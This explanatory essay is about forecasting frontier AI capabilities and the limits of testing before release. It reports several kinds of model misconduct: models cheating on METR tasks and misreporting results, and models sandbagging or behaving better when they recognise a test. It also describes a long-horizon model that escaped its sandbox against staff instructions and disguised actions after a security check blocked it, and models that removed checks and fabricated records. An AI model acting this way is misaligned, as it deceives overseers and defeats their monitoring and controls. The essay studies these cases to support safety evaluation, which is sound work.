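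A forecast that extended the trend from before the change of slope would have predicted about half the progress that followed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places the change at about the time that developers began to use reinforcement learning more heavily and to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An index that Epoch built from another benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task. So a developer's choice of training tasks can speed up progress on one benchmark without speeding it up on another.

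METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a more concrete unit. It measures the length of software tasks by how long skilled people take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this 50 per cent horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the update, says the horizon doubles about every three and a half months for recent models, compared with METR's old estimate of every seven months. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year rather than about 3.3-fold.

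The horizons have also become harder to measure. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5, in August 2025, was 65 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes, or two doublings. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it was 6 to 98 hours, or four doublings. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge such a model. By May, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. The entire release buffer in the previous section's worked example was two and a half doublings, so a developer relying on this measure could not tell whether it had any buffer.

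Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more abruptly. The benchmark puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions and scores how well it works out what to do. People can solve every environment. When the ARC Prize foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September with the same standard software around the model.

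The rise looks much steadier, and less like a threshold, when the scores are converted to log-odds. The log-odds of a score q is ln(q/(1 − q)), which stretches out the ends of the range from 0 to 100 per cent. On this scale ARC-AGI-3 went from −5.3 in March to −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September, or about 1.1 points a month and then about 1.0. The calculation simplifies by treating the score as a pass rate, and three models from two companies do not make a reliable trend. A forecaster in March could not have done this calculation, because there was only one result, close to zero, and nothing to show how fast scores would rise.

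Even the smooth measures are smooth partly because of how people construct them. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Epoch's index to IQ. In both, statistical assumptions set the size of a point, so ten points near the top need not represent the same gain as ten points near the bottom. According to the post, the acceleration in Epoch's index and in METR's horizons may also come from the same measurement artefact, because people choose benchmarks in response to what models can already do. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of real acceleration than it seems.

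### Could perplexity serve as a control parameter?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to pay attention to the loss itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a very large predictor. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss, and measures it on code from its own software.

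Pachocki matched falling loss values to the abilities that OpenAI saw at each one. For each value, the table adds the perplexity and the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
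|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | New abilities, which OpenAI cannot yet name |

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. They would then agree on the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

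The proposal treats perplexity much as a lake manager treats nutrient load. Nutrient load is useful because the manager can measure it before the lake turns, the lake depends on it in a fairly stable way, and earlier lakes give some idea of where the trouble starts. Perplexity does well on the first condition. Engineers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage when a model starts to act in the world, and it may indicate abilities that nobody has written a test for. They can also measure it on each copy saved during a run, though readings partway through a run understate the final model's ability, because the loss usually drops further when engineers shrink the adjustments near the end.

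Perplexity is also a better guide than computing power, which lawmakers have relied on so far. McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that figure to decide which models count as frontier models. Better training methods have weakened the link between computing power and ability, so a model can be among the strongest in the world and still fall below the legal threshold.

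The link between perplexity and ability is not stable either. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the most important being that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. The figures below are from his article, as 机器之心 reports them. The last column is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Losses are comparable only within one company, because each company measures them on different text.

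| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
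| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, equal to about a year and a half of improvement at Epoch's recent rate of progress. A loss limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. The gain in points for a given fall in loss varies even among newer models. Anthropic gained 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with a fall in loss of 0.002, and 6.9 points between Fable 5.2 and its unreleased model with a fall six times as large. Ability therefore depends on at least two control parameters, the quality of pretraining and the amount of reinforcement learning, and developers limited on one can still improve their models through the other.

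Pachocki acknowledges this gap. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes his essay on the metric's weaknesses. One is that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Another is that no model can reach a loss of zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the floor is. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A control parameter that behaves this way gives developers less warning of capability jumps as models near the floor, where they need it most.

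Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that abilities would appear at the perplexity levels they did, and Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports the measure but doubts how much it explains. He notes that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once log-perplexity reached about 0.76, but everything else about the models was improving in the same months. He also notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress over almost three years came from later stages of training.

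*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a log-perplexity of 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70, the start of the window in which Pachocki expects new abilities, in about two and a half months, and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only part of it to automation.

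Some of the bend may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can change even if the model predicts the text equally well. A loss of 0.8 on tokens that average four bytes shows the same skill as a loss of 1.0 on tokens that average five, since both come to 0.2 per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, suggested that companies may need to compare their models per byte for this reason. Microsoft could report a directly comparable figure, 0.819, only because OpenAI let it use the same test set and the two companies share a tokenizer.

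A limit on pre-training perplexity would also give companies a reason to make their perplexity look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because the loss on a token with probability zero is infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a company that changes its training objective is cheating or just doing research. Kaplan thinks such distortions would cost a company almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low loss. Making a general ability score look worse, however, would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

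Larsen and colleagues also expect an overhang of unused training methods, rather than unused chips, and a company that left the agreement could apply all of those methods in one run. They think post-training alone might also produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still favour the proposal as it stands, because it would slow development and could become stricter over time.

Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has traced some recent incidents partly to flawed ones. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, and misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this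 evidence preliminary, since the largest model also seemed the most aware that Anthropic was testing it. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with ability measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Smooth ability, abrupt consequences

Even if developers found a measure of ability that rose smoothly, the consequences could still be abrupt. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses nuclear fission to explain why. In a lump of uranium, each neutron causes on average k new ones. Adding uranium raises k smoothly, and nothing about a single collision changes when k passes 1. But over a thousand generations, the number of neutrons shrinks about 23,000-fold at k = 0.99 and grows about 21,000-fold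 at k = 1.01.

The first nuclear reactor supports the optimists in one respect. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as it stacked layers of uranium and graphite, and could forecast the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. The physicists knew the threshold was k = 1, could measure how far they were from it, and reached it deliberately, with control rods in place. AI developers can measure several things, but no theory gives them an equivalent of k = 1.

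Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence has at least one threshold of this kind. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times the size. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans went to the moon. The supplement concedes that the comparison may fail, because AI models had some knowledge of language and science from the start. It also suggests other missing pieces, such as long-term memory, that might make everything else work together once someone adds them.

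In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano replies to the chimpanzee argument that evolution did not select chimpanzees for building technology or accumulating culture, so a small change in selection could produce a large gain. AI companies are already trying hard to make models useful, which should leave fewer large gains available. This reply is stronger for abilities that companies sell and test every week than for abilities that nobody is trying to build. Pachocki says that the abilities he expects next may be ones that OpenAI does not test for.

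The history of technology is a rough guide to how often ability itself jumps. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts examined nearly 40 technological trends and found ten single events that each added more than a century of progress at the previous rate. These included nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. The researchers chose many of the trends because somebody already suspected a jump, so a random sample would probably contain fewer. Large jumps are therefore rare, but a developer who plans for the largest plausible s cannot rule one out on historical grounds.

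The consequences also depend on what happens when an attempt fails. In the 20-step example, a model with p = 0.80 completes the task about once in 87 attempts. An attacker who can try 20 times without anyone noticing has a 21 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. At p = 0.90 the chance is 93 per cent, although the model would still fail about seven times out of eight in a test of single attempts. If one failure alerts the defenders, the attacker gains little until p is much higher. The same smooth rise in p can therefore create a sudden danger at very different values of p, depending on facts about the target that a test of the model does not measure.

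In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind explicitly assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not jump far when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise smoothly. Like OpenAI, they rely on this to learn from each generation of models before the next. They allow that progress could still be fast in calendar time, because AI that speeds up research would make the inputs grow faster. Epoch's index and most of METR's record fit the assumption fairly well. The step from GPT-4o to o3 fits it only if inputs include reinforcement learning, which a developer tracking only pretraining would have missed.

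## What do tests before release fail to show?

Even a developer that could forecast the next jump perfectly would need to know how capable its current model is, and a test score gives only a lower bound on its ability. A model that completes a task can do it, but one that fails may still have the ability. The testers may have used a poor prompt or the wrong tools, or ended the attempt too soon. The model may also have held back, as it does when its safety training leads it to refuse. The quantity e in the stopping conditions is the gap between the score and the model's real ability.

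A model can fail a test many times in a row before release and still succeed afterwards. Suppose testers give a model 50 attempts at breaking into a practice server and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, because at that rate 50 failures in a row happen about one time in 20. If the rate is that high, an outsider who makes another 50 attempts with the same prompts and tools has about a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

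*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that large benchmarks measure average performance, while a safety decision depends on the best a system can do with ample resources and a person to clear away incidental obstacles, such as a crashed server. People can give this help on a handful of tasks but not on hundreds. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions, so that others know what nobody tried.

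The shortfall can be bigger than the step from one model to the next. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 METR work on tasks where a model acts on its own with tools. For some of those tasks, changing the method of elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do) made much more difference than changing the version of the model. In the worked example of a safety buffer, e was half of s, but on such tasks e could be larger than s.

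### Experiments with hidden abilities

Researchers can measure what a test misses if they hid the ability themselves, because they then know the model's real ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

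Fine-tuning worked best. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor demonstrations left the models well short of their real level, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse in mathematics when the imitated model was so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write the demonstrations. This gap is serious because some of the most worrying abilities would be of this kind.

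A later experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), added testers who did not know which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. The first, Cedar, imitated a smaller model on almost every kind of task. The second, Oak, did so only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual spacing. The other three hid nothing, but the team gave two of them harmless quirks, such as switching languages in mid-thought, to confuse the testers.

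The testers first spent 160 working hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two dishonest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. They identified Cedar as dishonest this time but lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak.

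Even so, training both hiding models on a single correct answer from the test restored their full performance. The testers ran out of time before they could try this on Oak's hacking exercises. The training also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score afterward does not prove that a model was hiding anything. This hardly matters for a gate based on ability, because the developer needs to know the higher score, not the reason for it.

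These results could err in either direction. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to hide abilities, so the models do not reason about the hiding in writing, which may make it harder to detect than hiding that arises by accident. Direct training may also make the abilities easier to unlock than if a model held back in pursuit of its own goal. Ten models, five of them from a practice round, and one team of testers are too few to establish a reliable detection rate.

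### Models that recognise a test

A model can hold back selectively only if it can tell a test from real use. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied an experimental stretch of the reinforcement learning that went into o3. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 2 per cent of cases early in the run and 20.6 per cent late. Covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers removed such mentions from the reasoning and fell when they inserted them. This pattern is worrying for a human gate, because the model behaves better while people are checking.

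Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, in a post OpenAI published in March 2026, add that the rise happened although nobody was training the model on alignment tests. The share of such remarks stayed at zero in capability tests, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who relies on those scores. The broader habit of reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored became more common in both kinds of test.

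Models may also think about graders and monitors more often than their written reasoning shows. In an OpenAI scenario that tempts a model to falsify a log, reasoning about graders and monitors fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of cases between the late experimental version and the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet say whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing down its other reasons.

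Newer figures are higher. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The score measures whether a model can tell tests from real use when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

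The four open models in that comparison scored from 0.78 to 0.81. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that these models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. So the problem does not depend on one company's training methods.

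It is less clear how models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six OpenAI models heed warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in comparable real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

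The explanation seems to be what a model thinks the test is about. A model succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when it correctly reasoned that the aim was to heed warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when it reasoned that the aim was to resist planted malicious instructions, presumably because a model on guard against planted text has a reason to ignore a warning. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong aim moved its results strongly in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones.

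Other evidence on the effect of test awareness is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Testers cannot correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from the score, because even the direction of the error varies between models and tests.

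The trend continued in OpenAI's later models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also did slightly worse on one set of biology tests, though slightly better on a harder set. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have underperformed deliberately. The small dip could also be due to chance, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

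### A model that METR could not measure

A lower bound is sound only if the successes behind it are genuine. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) counts it as cheating to exploit a flaw in the test or use a method that the task forbids, such as extracting hidden code that contains the expected answer. The 50 per cent time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. The last column of the table applies each result to the developer in the worked example, whose invented danger threshold was 160 hours.

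| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval | What the developer in the example could safely do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Train a successor and release |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Neither |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range | Neither, because the model is already past the danger threshold |

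The lowest and highest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, and neither is obviously right. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a flaw in the test takes some skill. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

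METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust, but it still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Relying on the trend is awkward for a gate, because each model is tested to find out whether it has departed from that trend.

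METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring. Because it was so open, and OpenAI's own monitoring had surfaced relevant incidents, METR expected the same methods to catch something worse. By the same logic, a future model that misbehaved much less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says the usual tests before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

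### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company gave a limited number of staff monitored access to the model.

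The model kept trying where earlier ones had given up. In one case, staff had told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat system, but it followed the task's instructions to post them publicly. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut it off from the outside world, and then published the results. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each action could seem acceptable even though the whole sequence was not.

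OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. A new monitor follows each whole session and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It gave no catch rate, and noted that a replayed model does not always attempt the same thing again. OpenAI restored limited access for staff and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

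OpenAI takes this as support for iterative deployment. In its view, no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should first release a model to a few users, watch closely and be ready to withdraw it. OpenAI did this, and the failures led to better tests before more people had access.

A critic can point out that the tests let the model through the gate to staff, and that monitoring of real use revealed the problem. The behaviour was also somewhat foreseeable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, traces it to training that taught the model not to give up, and the model kept trying even at the limits of its sandbox. A company that trains for persistence has good reason to test what its model does at a barrier, and to run the test for longer than an hour.

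Both readings fit the facts, but they have different implications for the optimists' argument. Staged use worked as a gate here because the early failures were mild and visible. It did not contain everything, however. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public posting, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it. The episode would have been much worse if the result had been one that nobody should publish.

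### Traits that people noticed after release

Some discoveries have come only after a model's release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March, one of its engineers published a post about the model's awareness of being evaluated in BrowseComp, a test of web research. Li and colleagues cite the post as a case of cheating that exploits such awareness. Anthropic may have noticed the behavior before the post appeared.

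*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a couple of days of outside testing after Claude Fable 5.2 was released. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When the testers added one line saying that the task was part of a behavioural benchmark, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

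Across the group's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the next most honest model. At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the problem. On closer inspection, some solutions misreported the numbers in their own code, and the model also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. The post calls its results very tentative, and the comparison with and without the added line comes from a single task. If the pattern holds, a developer that relied on obvious tests of cheating would have overestimated how much the new model had improved.

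Both cases concern how a model behaves under test, not a dangerous ability that everybody had missed. Greenblatt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people knew of only a few natural failures of elicitation, so they had to create artificial ones. That supports the optimists up to a point, but we would also expect few known failures if hidden abilities are hard to find. Any list of known failures also overrepresents those that people found quickly.

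### How far better testing narrows the gap

Fine-tuning has the strongest experimental support, because correct demonstrations recovered the hidden ability in both experiments. Its main constraint is the quality of the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their results weaken the conclusions people can draw from such a test. They also caution that the method does not measure what a model gains from tools and software that people add later.

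Repeated testing helps if the tests change. According to *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with AI agents that search for failures using a lot of computing power. Infobae reports that these agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records. OpenAI concedes that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even when it is based on real conversations.

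In its July account, OpenAI reported that improving a model's results on tests drawn from real incidents also made it safer in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if a company turns every failure it catches into a test and trains until the model passes, it may favour models that behave well only when they expect bad behaviour to be caught.

Outside evaluators bring independence, but they need access to the models. METR had the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, but still could not produce a reliable number. Its agreement with OpenAI let the company block conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its findings. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models' awareness of being tested increasingly undermines evaluations that show testers only inputs and outputs.

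On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Depending on the assessment, they can see saved copies of models from partway through training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether monitoring would reveal it. It can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo's team of six has four months. METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, has recently doubled in slightly less time than that.

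## How much more can a released model do once others build on it?

After a model's release, other people connect it to new tools, write better instructions for it, let it work for longer, fine-tune it or run many copies at once. None of this takes a large training run, so it bypasses the gates developers build around training. The release condition represents the combined gain with one term, g, which the worked example set at an invented value of two doublings of task length. The evidence on its real size varies greatly by task.

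### Measuring a gain in units of training

Tom Davidson, whose forecast Scott Alexander was discussing, helped make such gains comparable. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted techniques that improve a model after its initial training, which they called post-training enhancements, into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a calculator or web browser. Prompting enhancements change the model's input text, for example by asking it to reason step by step. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's work, perhaps by storing notes and handing subtasks to other copies. Solution-choice enhancements produce many answers and pick one. Data enhancements supply better material for fine-tuning.

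These techniques improve different benchmarks by different amounts, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into the extra training that would have produced it:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with computing power C.
2. Add the enhancement to the same model and measure the new score p*.
3. Estimate the computing power C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.

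The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions of fact, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain on those questions is more than 20. On translation the gain was about 1, meaning no improvement, even though one of the tools was a translator.

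Sometimes the researchers had to interpolate. In one mathematics test, 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 percentage points, while a better method of checking answers raised it by 8. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better method gives the same gain as 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with before |
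|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | The same |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
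| Data | Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions to puzzles | Over 22 on a programming test | 0.04% | The same |

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. The researchers estimated that the computing for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so those shares come to less than $500,000 and less than $5,000, excluding labour.

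Anthropic's policy of the same year aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. A technique that helps as much as 20 times more training on one benchmark would exceed that buffer on that benchmark. Overall, it would be worth much less than 20 times the training, because a tool like a calculator helps only with arithmetic, while more training helps with almost everything. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that gains do not multiply, so that two fivefold techniques would together give less than a 25-fold gain, but they had too little data to check.

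The researchers ran no experiments of their own and took their figures from papers whose authors had chosen the benchmarks. A high ratio can simply mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. When the researchers repeated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, the gain was smaller.

The survey is also out of date because developers now apply some of these techniques before release. Users once had to ask for step-by-step reasoning, but companies now train it into their models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain from the early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on three tests of science and mathematics. A developer can measure that gain before release, so it does not need to allow for it in g.

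The survey also reported little about agents, which are models that act on their own through software. A bare model cannot attempt most of the tasks that people give to agents, so there is nothing to compare the agents with. The agents of 2023 could search files for a password but failed to set up a Bitcoin wallet.

### Longer runs

Anyone who pays for more tokens gives a reasoning model more time to plan, try things and correct mistakes, but testers usually limit how many it can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and another evaluator, Irregular, raised that limit on their private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released around November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run with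 the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

AISI later converted the effect into task length, the unit of the worked example. Its *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. That sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings, more than the example's whole allowance for g. When AISI tested seven models on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

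A user could buy the larger budget on the day of release, so most of this gain belongs in e, the ability that the tests missed. The gain belongs in g if the budget is too expensive at release but becomes cheap later. The release condition adds e and g, so the release line is the same either way, provided the developer counts the gain only once.

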